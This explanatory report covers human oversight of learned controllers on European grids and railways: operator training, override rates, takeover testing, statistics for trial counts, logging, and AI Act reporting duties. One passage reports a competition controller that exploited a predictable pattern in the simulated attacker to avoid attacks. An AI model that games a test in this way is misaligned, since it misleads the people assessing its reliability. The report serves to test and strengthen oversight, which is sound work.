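There is little direct evidence on grid operators, mainly because they have had little AI support to become dependent on. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described AI decision support in transmission operators' control rooms as still in its infancy. It is still easy to estimate how much practice operators will get. If 30 operators share the shifts and someone has to take over from the controller once a month, each operator will do so once every two and a half years on average.

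### The dispute over human oversight as a policy

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also concludes that the policies legitimise flawed and controversial systems, because officials can point to the human supervisor instead of fixing the algorithm or deciding not to use it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before approving the system.

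In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose four conditions a supervisor must meet for oversight to be effective. The examples in the table apply these conditions to grids and railways.

| Condition | In a control room or cab | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the person can change what the system does or its effects | The override reaches the breaker or the brake | The stop button works, but only after the line has tripped |
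| Epistemic access: the person can find out what matters | The screen shows the next planned steps and the N-1 result | A dispatcher sees the proposed train order but not the delay it causes elsewhere |
| Self-control: the person can act on their own decision | The operator is rested and has time to think | A driver is drowsy after two hours of monitoring |
| Fitting intentions: the person wants to fulfil the role | The operator wants to catch mistakes | The operator confirms everything because rejections require paperwork |

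The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Green could accept all four conditions and reply that real supervisors rarely meet them, and Sterz and colleagues don't claim that supervisors usually do. The remaining disagreement is largely empirical and depends on the particular person, task and system. However, Green's point about legitimising bad systems would still apply even if a supervisor met all four conditions.

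#### What the evidence supports for trained professionals

Green's argument is based mostly on officials who use algorithms to help make decisions about people, for example in the courts. A judge may never learn whether a risk score was wrong. Grid operators and dispatchers are better placed to learn when to trust a system, because they usually see the results of their decisions within minutes or hours, can test alternatives in a simulator beforehand, and work within measurable physical limits.

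Some evidence also suggests that laboratory findings don't transfer well to such workplaces. Many experiments support the "lumberjack model", in which more automation improves routine performance but makes things worse when it fails (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) considered the support for this model weak in complex work. They tested it with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). Nuclear crews are probably a better comparison for grid operators than students in a laboratory are, though following a procedure is easier than judging an unfamiliar topology action.

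The claim that people can never oversee these systems is therefore unproven for control rooms. The experiments with train drivers and Parasuraman and Manzey's review give good support to the weaker claim that professional training is not enough. There is direct evidence of slower reactions among drivers, but almost no direct evidence either way for grid operators who supervise learned controllers. That is a reason to test these operators rather than assume they will cope.

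The AI Act avoids one version of the mistake Green describes, because adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. But the provider of a grid controller assesses the oversight measures internally, so nobody outside the company has to see evidence that the measures work before the controller goes into service. Other industries are starting to ask for such evidence. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail, for instance because the reviewer has incomplete information or the approval step comes at the wrong point.

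### Who gets the blame

A supervisor with a legal duty to supervise may be held responsible even for a failure they couldn't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver, but here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, having had control of the brakes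 and neglected the task, but Uber had created a job that many people would eventually do badly.

In the Dutch simulation, some train drivers reasoned that they would remain responsible for the train and could be held accountable for the automation's errors. Dressler and colleagues prefer the term "usage error" to "human error" because the cause may be a system that doesn't suit its users.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on individual operators, but it doesn't shield those operators from criminal law or from their employers. Veto mode exposes them most, because when an operator doesn't block an action, the log can look like consent. A fairer record would include when the warning appeared, how long the operator had to respond and what else was on the screen. If the operator had less time than anyone would need to intervene, investigators should look at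 whoever assigned a person to the task.

A company should also commit in writing not to punish an override made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary and expensive. Without such a rule, operators may be reluctant to use the authority that Article 26(2) requires them to have. An operator who rejects a sound topology action, costs the company €200,000 in redispatch and then has to explain this to a manager will hesitate next time. The company still needs to learn from the case, but it can discuss the decision without rating the operator. The rail safety directive supports this approach by requiring companies to promote a culture of trust and learning.

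### Staffing, practice and training

#### Enough people for a takeover

A learned controller may let one operator supervise three areas that used to need two people. Suppose running each area by hand takes 40 minutes of work an hour. If the controller fails in all three, the control room has 120 minutes of work an hour, and one operator can do at most 60. Colleagues at home won't arrive within a ten-minute limit. The company therefore has to staff the room for a takeover or show that the fallback controller can run the areas the operator can't.

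Long, quiet shifts also need planning. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich recommend that drivers alternate between monitoring and manual driving during a shift. One Dutch train operator's simulations raised the possibility of restricting automatic driving to set periods. Dressler and colleagues mention that drivers may need help to stay engaged after ten minutes of automatic driving. Control rooms can rotate people between supervising the controller, planning the next day and coordinating maintenance. They should avoid rotating just before a storm, because the new person would need time to catch up.

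Small tasks can also help. In TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, a technique for keeping drivers engaged on a monotonous run seemed to increase their workload and make them feel more alert and rested. The simulator couldn't measure reaction times precisely enough to show whether they also drove more safely.

Mussi and colleagues argue that supervisors should become "directors" who give AI agents goals and instructions, because passive supervisors quickly lose vigilance and eventually skill. A grid operator might tell the controller to keep a particular substation unsplit this afternoon and to reduce the load in the north first. This gives the operator a reason to follow what happens next. They base the idea on human-factors research but did not test it in this article, and a director who issues instructions once a shift could become just as passive.

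Another method is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the controller's proposal. For example, the operator could first mark the line that seems most at risk. *The Illusion of Opting* describes "cognitive forcing functions" of this kind as attempts to reduce over-reliance by prompting people to think. These functions take time, so they suit day-ahead planning better than responding to a line that is about to trip.

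#### Manual operation and simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them regular simulator practice where that isn't possible. Grids and railways need both. Live practice keeps routine skills fresh and shows whether the manual procedures still work, but a company can allow it only when the system is calm, so operators have to practise for emergencies in the simulator.

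On a grid, one operator could practise running a lightly loaded area by hand for an hour while the controller calculates its own actions but doesn't display them. Comparing the operator's actions with the controller's afterwards also teaches the operator about the controller. The hour may add redispatch costs, which the company should budget for as training. A railway dispatcher can practise by setting the train order without the controller's advice on a quiet evening.

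No published study appears to establish how many simulator hours the supervisor of a learned controller needs. A company can estimate how often to hold training sessions by testing its operators one, three and six months after training. If they can still diagnose a fault within the time budget after three months but not after six, three months is the longest interval between sessions that the company could defend. The sessions should concentrate on diagnosis and choice of remedy, since aviation research suggests that these skills fade first. For train drivers, a useful score is their distance from the hazard when they begin emergency braking. *Level of automation*, by Spring, McIntosh and colleagues, used this measure to compare four levels of train automation in a study of 40 students.

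A simulator can only reproduce faults that someone has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies rather than specific responses. For a grid operator, this might mean practising how to find a wrong measurement without being told beforehand that there is one. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable automatic systems, which people rarely have to take over from, may need the greatest investment in training. Managers who judge the need for training by the number of takeovers will be tempted to provide less of it.

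#### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, the EU replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Under the new text, companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislature explained that the stricter duty did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones, but the softer duty also applies to large grid and rail companies. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

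The change matters little for a high-risk grid controller, because Article 26(2) separately requires competent and trained supervisors. It matters more for a train rescheduling tool outside the high-risk class, where Article 4 was the main training duty in the Act. Dispatchers using such a tool now depend mostly on the competence rules in railway safety law.

Supervisors need general AI literacy, but they also need to know the limits of the specific controller they oversee. An operator won't find out from a course on how neural networks learn that the controller ignores the N-1 rule, or that it has never been trained on a winter night with two lines out for maintenance.

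### Reading override rates

The share of proposals that supervisors reject is easy to collect and easy to misread. Let w be the share of the controller's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those that the operators reject, and f the share of sound proposals that they also reject. The override rate r is then:

$$r = wc + (1-w)f$$

Two control rooms can have the same 2% override rate even though operators in one miss far more wrong proposals. For example, 2% of the controller's proposals might be wrong in the first room, where operators reject 90% of those and 0.2% of the sound ones. In the second, 10% might be wrong, and operators reject 15% of those and 0.55% of the sound ones. Out of every 1,000 proposals, operators in the first room accept 2 wrong ones, and operators in the second accept 85.

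The company can interpret a very low rejection rate once it has an independent estimate, from simulator tests, of the share of proposals that are wrong. If those tests suggest that 3% are wrong, 300 live proposals should include about nine wrong ones. If the operators rejected none of the 300, either the controller does better in service than in the tests or the operators are no longer checking. The company can find out which by having other staff review a random sample of the proposals without time pressure.

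A very high rejection rate may mean that the controller is poor, that it lacks information the operators have, or that the operators distrust it. The rate of about 30% around Frankfurt could reflect any of these. A sudden change in the rate is often more informative than its level. A fall from 12% to 3% in the month after a staff cut deserves investigation, even if 3% would be normal elsewhere.

Rejection rates for individual operators call for more caution. An operator who reviews 200 proposals a month and rejects 5% in the long run will reject 10 in an average month, but chance can easily move the monthly count between 4 and 16. Rankings based on such figures will mostly reflect luck. They may also change the behaviour managers want to measure, since an operator who knows that a low rate looks careless can reject a few harmless proposals each week.

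## Testing the override and keeping the evidence

A company can't tell from daily override rates whether operators would stop a harmful action, so it has to create dangerous situations deliberately and measure what happens. It should start where a failure would do no harm and move to live equipment only when earlier results justify it.

### Five measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection time | From the first detectable sign of a problem to the supervisor's first response to it |
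| Takeover time | From the supervisor's command to confirmation that the learned controller no longer has control |
| Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that the supervisor prevents or reverses within the time budget, as a share of all harmful actions |
| Sound actions wrongly overridden | Sound actions that the supervisor rejects or reverses, as a share of all sound actions |
| State after takeover | On a grid, line loadings and N-1 compliance after, say, 5 and 30 minutes; for a train, where it stopped and how far from the hazard |

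Between detection and the takeover command, the supervisor diagnoses the problem and decides what to do. The company should record this time too, because a better display may shorten it, whereas a faster stop button would not.

The two shares belong together. An operator who cancels everything stops every harmful action, but also every useful one.

The company should report the slowest takeovers and the share that missed the deadline, because an average can hide late ones. Suppose operators have seven minutes to take over, and they need four minutes in 19 of 20 trials and 15 minutes in the other. The average is about four and a half minutes, well within the limit, even though one takeover in 20 came too late.

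### Tests without supervisors

The first tests cover only the command path, from the supervisor's button to the breaker or brake. Engineers can replace the learned policy with a script that sends bad commands as fast as possible. They then press stop while the script is running, while its computer hangs and while the network is overloaded. The path passes if the equipment confirms the supervisor's command in time, no later command from the script gets through, and the lock stays on after a restart. At ten seconds each, 3,000 such tests take about eight hours.

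Communication faults need particular attention when the supervisor is far away. Europe's Rail's *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) describes tests in which people drove trains to and from their parking tracks by remote control. Video took 150 to 200 milliseconds to reach the driver's screen. At 40 km/h, a train moves about two metres in that time. The connection worked well on most runs, but a music festival with 17,500 visitors next to the test site overloaded the network and made remote driving impossible. A stop command sent over the same network could fail too, so the train has to brake automatically when it loses the connection. Engineers should test this on a congested network as well as with an unplugged cable.

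Next, engineers inject faults into a simulator. They can feed the controller a wrong measurement, jam a breaker, delay the data or freeze the software halfway through a switching plan. They can also make the controller propose a plausible action that breaks the N-1 rule. Recorded events make these tests more realistic. *GridAssist*, a project on distribution grids at the German university FAU, reconstructs disturbances from field data and simulates them in real time. It connects its assistance systems through the standard protocols that control centres use.

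The faults must also be unpredictable. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimisation-based controller built for a 2026 competition organised around AI4REALNET. The simulated attacker never started a new attack in a region where one of its target lines was already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the loading allowed. Over 764 simulated weeks, the controller faced 62 attacks with this tactic and 2,378 without it. It completed 706 of the weeks with the tactic and 679 without it. As Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out, the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. A company that always injects the same five faults may likewise end up with a controller and operators that are good only at those five.

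### Trials with supervisors

The third stage adds the people who will do the job. Each trial should last long enough for their attention to fade, and most of the controller's actions should be sound. Participants should include average and inexperienced operators, not just the enthusiasts who helped design the tool. Someone outside their shift should choose the faults.

AI4REALNET has the most developed plan for such trials on European grids and railways. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes the project's evaluation framework, which has 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for workload and trust. Separate software agents inject disturbances such as simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the researchers measure how well the system recovers. According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the results will come from two validation campaigns.

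Much less has been published on tests with people. In a May 2026 version of CORDIS's list of the project's papers, one title describes a trial with grid operators and none describes a trial with train dispatchers. Trials with dispatchers may be under way or published elsewhere.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes the grid trial of TenneT's GridOptions tool. The researchers tested it with all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time in the control room. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the congested hours and opening the drawing of a substation. Three later carried out broader tasks freely while the researchers recorded them.

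| Measure | Operators | Result (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

Four operators made no mistakes, two asked a question near the end and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. These are good results for a day-ahead screen, but they don't show whether anyone would catch a bad recommendation, because the tool never gave one. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it next. They also chose two of the three operators in the second round for their excellent results in the first, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the later scores. The workload and usability scores are therefore probably better than a typical user's would be. The tool also only gives advice, so the operators had no controller to take over from.

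In a later TenneT study, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators in two sessions to think aloud as they worked. As a problem came closer to real time, the forecast became more certain and operators had less time to act. The scenarios in a trial should therefore include both a vague problem expected tomorrow and a clear one that leaves five minutes, since success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

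### From parallel operation to live use

In the fourth stage, the learned controller reads live data and calculates actions, but the command selector blocks them all while operators run the grid or railway as usual. Engineers can then check how often the controller would have broken a limit, raised a false alarm or met a state outside its tested range.

Parallel operation also exposes faults in the connections between systems. On the competition platform, the controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues took its grid model from a copy that never updated, so some of its calculations kept using the initial topology after it had changed. This fault did not occur in the researchers' own test runs.

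Parallel operation, in which the controller runs alongside the operators without acting on the grid, can't test what would have happened after the controller's choice first differed from theirs. It also can't test whether operators become complacent, because they are still doing all the work themselves.

Limited live use comes next. A grid company might connect the controller to two substations, on weekdays when loads are light and with a second operator present. The company should write down beforehand what would end the trial, such as one late takeover or any unexplained switching operation. Supervisors should also take over at planned times when nothing is wrong, to test the whole override path on real equipment.

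DB InfraGO introduced its dispatching assistant in a similar way, though the assistant only gives advice. It began with a pilot on the Berlin S-Bahn in 2020 and was active in four regions by 2025 (Railway Gazette, *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*). *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) explains that launching across the network immediately would have left too much uncertainty about how the software would perform and whether dispatchers would accept it.

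The first days of live use need extra caution. On their first day in the Europe's Rail tests, drivers experienced motion sickness and a higher workload, and had trouble judging speed and braking distance and recognising signals. A company should not assume that experienced drivers will be good remote supervisors from the start.

The last stage has no end point. Supervisors repeat the drills every few months and after each update to the controller, and if the results are poor, the system returns to an earlier stage. Dressler and colleagues recommend tracking the readiness of people and organisations as well as that of the technology, so a finished controller may be held back until its supervisors are ready.

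### How many takeovers are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successful takeovers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a company needs enough successes that such a run would have a probability of at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 5%, this gives 59 takeovers without a failure. For a limit of 1%, it gives 299. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the limit. If some takeovers fail, the company needs more trials to support the same limit:

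| Failures | Trials for a limit of 5% | Trials for a limit of 1% | Trials for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | About 6,290 |

The company has to decide before testing how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If it keeps testing until it gets 59 successes in a row, even a poor system will eventually pass. If engineers fix a fault after a failure, only trials of the corrected version count.

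A small trial cannot rule out a high failure rate. Even if each of the eight TenneT operators had successfully completed one takeover, the true failure rate could have been as high as 31%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but ten takeovers by one operator are not, because someone who misreads a display once will probably misread it again. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike one person's results are. Suppose 30 operators each complete ten takeovers without a failure, and ρ is 0.2. The 300 trials then count as about 107 independent trials, which gives a limit of roughly 3% instead of 1%.

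Test results can also depend on which scenarios are used. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that a new setting of their controller scored 16.5 points higher than the old one on ten scenarios. On 208 others, it scored only 0.78 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Real takeovers happen too rarely to replace simulator trials. At one a month, a control room would need almost five years to collect 59 takeovers, and a company that retrains its controller every three months would have replaced it about 20 times by then. A claim that human takeovers fail less than 1% of the time therefore has to rest mainly on simulator trials. For failure limits far below 1%, a company should rely on technical barriers, which it can test thousands of times.

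### Why rehearsed drills overstate performance

To take over successfully, the supervisor must notice the problem, choose the right response in time and have a working command path. If the probabilities of these are 80%, 95% and 99.9%, about 76% of real takeovers will succeed. A drill that starts when an instructor announces a fault skips the first step, so its success rate will be about 95%.

Participants in a scheduled drill are rested, expect something to go wrong and may have heard about the scenario from colleagues. If the controller makes a mistake every ten minutes, they have good reason to check everything, but in service months may pass between mistakes.

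The company can reduce this bias by scheduling drills at random times, including during long quiet periods, and writing new scenarios for each round. It should report first attempts separately, because later ones partly measure memory. Unannounced drills should run on a simulator desk while a colleague covers the real grid; otherwise, an operator could mistake a real emergency for an exercise. Some bias will remain because people know that a simulator can't cause a blackout, so an assessor should treat the result as optimistic.

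### Records of an override

An investigator who wasn't in the control room should be able to reconstruct an override from the logs alone. For that, the systems need synchronised clocks and records that answer these questions:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the controller know? | Its inputs as received, including any wrong measurements |
| What did it want to do? | The proposed action, the expected next steps and any result from the action filter |
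| Which version was it? | Versions of the policy, action filter and grid model |
| What could the supervisor see? | The alarms and proposals on the screen, with the time each appeared |
| What did the supervisor do? | Every acknowledgement, rejection and command |
| What did the equipment do? | The source of each command and the confirmed positions of breakers, points or brakes |
| What happened next? | The state of the system until handback, and the reason recorded afterwards |

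The fourth row is easy to forget. Without it, nobody can tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never received one.

When a recommendation from DB InfraGO's assistant goes unused, a record of train movements alone would not show whether the dispatcher disagreed with it or had no time to act on it. Zieger and Richta explain that the advice appears in a separate window, so a dispatcher who agrees with it has to find the trains in the main control system and telephone the signaller. Some recommendations therefore go unused, especially when many conflicts arise at once. Dispatchers can give a thumbs up or down, but this feedback is anonymous. In the planned version, the dispatcher and the signaller will each accept or reject the advice on screen, which would produce a much better record if the system stores both decisions.

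Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The article doesn't specify what to record about an override, so a provider could log the controller's outputs without recording what was on the operator's screen. The deployer should ask in its contract for records of each override and what the screen showed at the time.

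Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a grid controller, because the company can't compare one winter with the next. A sensible minimum is two years, with records of takeovers and drills kept for as long as the controller is in service. Logs that identify operators are personal data, so the company has to restrict who can read them and for what purpose.

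A deployer that suspends a system under Article 26(5) because it may present a risk must inform the provider and the authority. An override that narrowly prevents a blackout may be reason enough to suspend the system, even though no harm occurred. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to grids.

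### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They must do so as soon as they establish that the AI system caused the incident or probably did, and within a fixed limit after they or the deployer learn of it:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
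| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The word "irreversible" makes it unclear whether the two-day reporting limit covers blackouts. A national blackout is serious, but the power usually comes back within a day or so, and a provider could therefore argue that the limit doesn't apply. That reading would exclude most blackouts from a rule that seems to be meant for them. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the cautious course is to send one within two days and settle the classification later.

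The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a learned controller, this means saving the exact policy, filter settings and logs, and postponing any retraining that would overwrite them.

Article 73 refers to systems "placed on the Union market", which arguably excludes a controller that a grid company builds only for itself. But under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the authority immediately. A grid company on its government's list of critical entities must also give initial notice of significant disruptions under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, normally within 24 hours. If that duty is equivalent to the AI Act's, Article 73(9) limits a provider's reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Before an incident occurs, the company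 should settle with the authorities which reports it must make.

Article 73 doesn't cover railway controllers in normal service, where accident reports follow railway law.

### Testing on a live grid or railway

Simulator trials need no permission under the AI Act. Live tests of a high-risk grid controller before it enters service come under Article 60. The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. If the authority doesn't respond in that time, the test is considered approved unless national law excludes tacit approval. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and qualified people must oversee it.

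People must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. Unlike Article 14(4)(d), which joins its options with "or", this condition uses "and". A grid company should therefore restrict live tests to switching operations that it has shown it can undo. It is less clear whether parallel operation, which uses real data but changes nothing, counts as a live test, so the provider should ask the authority first.

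A provider can also test inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that each member state must have running by 2 August 2027. For railways, sandboxes become available only once railway law includes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Until then, high-risk railway systems can be tested under Article 60a in member states that allow it. Those states must adopt a framework for live tests and notify the Commission before applying it. Each test must comply with both the framework and the applicable railway rules, and the authorities must remove practical obstacles, including those in procedures for access to public infrastructure.

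The six-month limit and Article 60(7) also apply here. Article 60(7) requires providers to report serious incidents that occur during tests, in accordance with Article 73. A learned driving controller can therefore be subject to the AI Act's reporting rules during its trial but not afterwards.

The provider also needs informed consent from the test's "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. A remote operator whose reactions the provider measures clearly qualifies. The Act doesn't specify whether a train passenger does, so the test plan should settle this before anyone boards.

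### A checklist for assessors

| Ask for | Accept it if | Investigate further if |
|---|---|---|
| Command-path results | They include a hung controller, a restart and an overloaded network | The company tested only a controller that was working normally |
| List of injected faults | It includes plausible harmful actions and changes each round | The developers chose every fault |
| Trial participants | They resemble the people on a normal night shift | They are volunteers or helped to design the tool |
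| Harmful actions stopped | Late interventions count as misses | The company leaves out the share of sound actions overridden |
| Takeover times | The report gives the slowest cases and the time budget | It gives only an average |
| State after takeover | The grid stayed within limits, or the train stopped somewhere safe | The test ended when the controller stopped |
| Number of trials | The company set it beforehand and allowed for repeated trials by the same people | Failures led to more trials until the target was met |
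| Version tested | It matches the version in service | The controller has changed since, and nobody repeated the drills |
| Log of one real override, chosen by the assessor | An outsider can reconstruct it | Nobody can tell what was on the screen |
| Incident procedure | Staff on duty can send a first report within two days and preserve the policy | The procedure depends on one manager or on the supplier's office hours |
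| Approval for live tests | The plan has an end date and conditions for stopping | The trial has become permanent operation |
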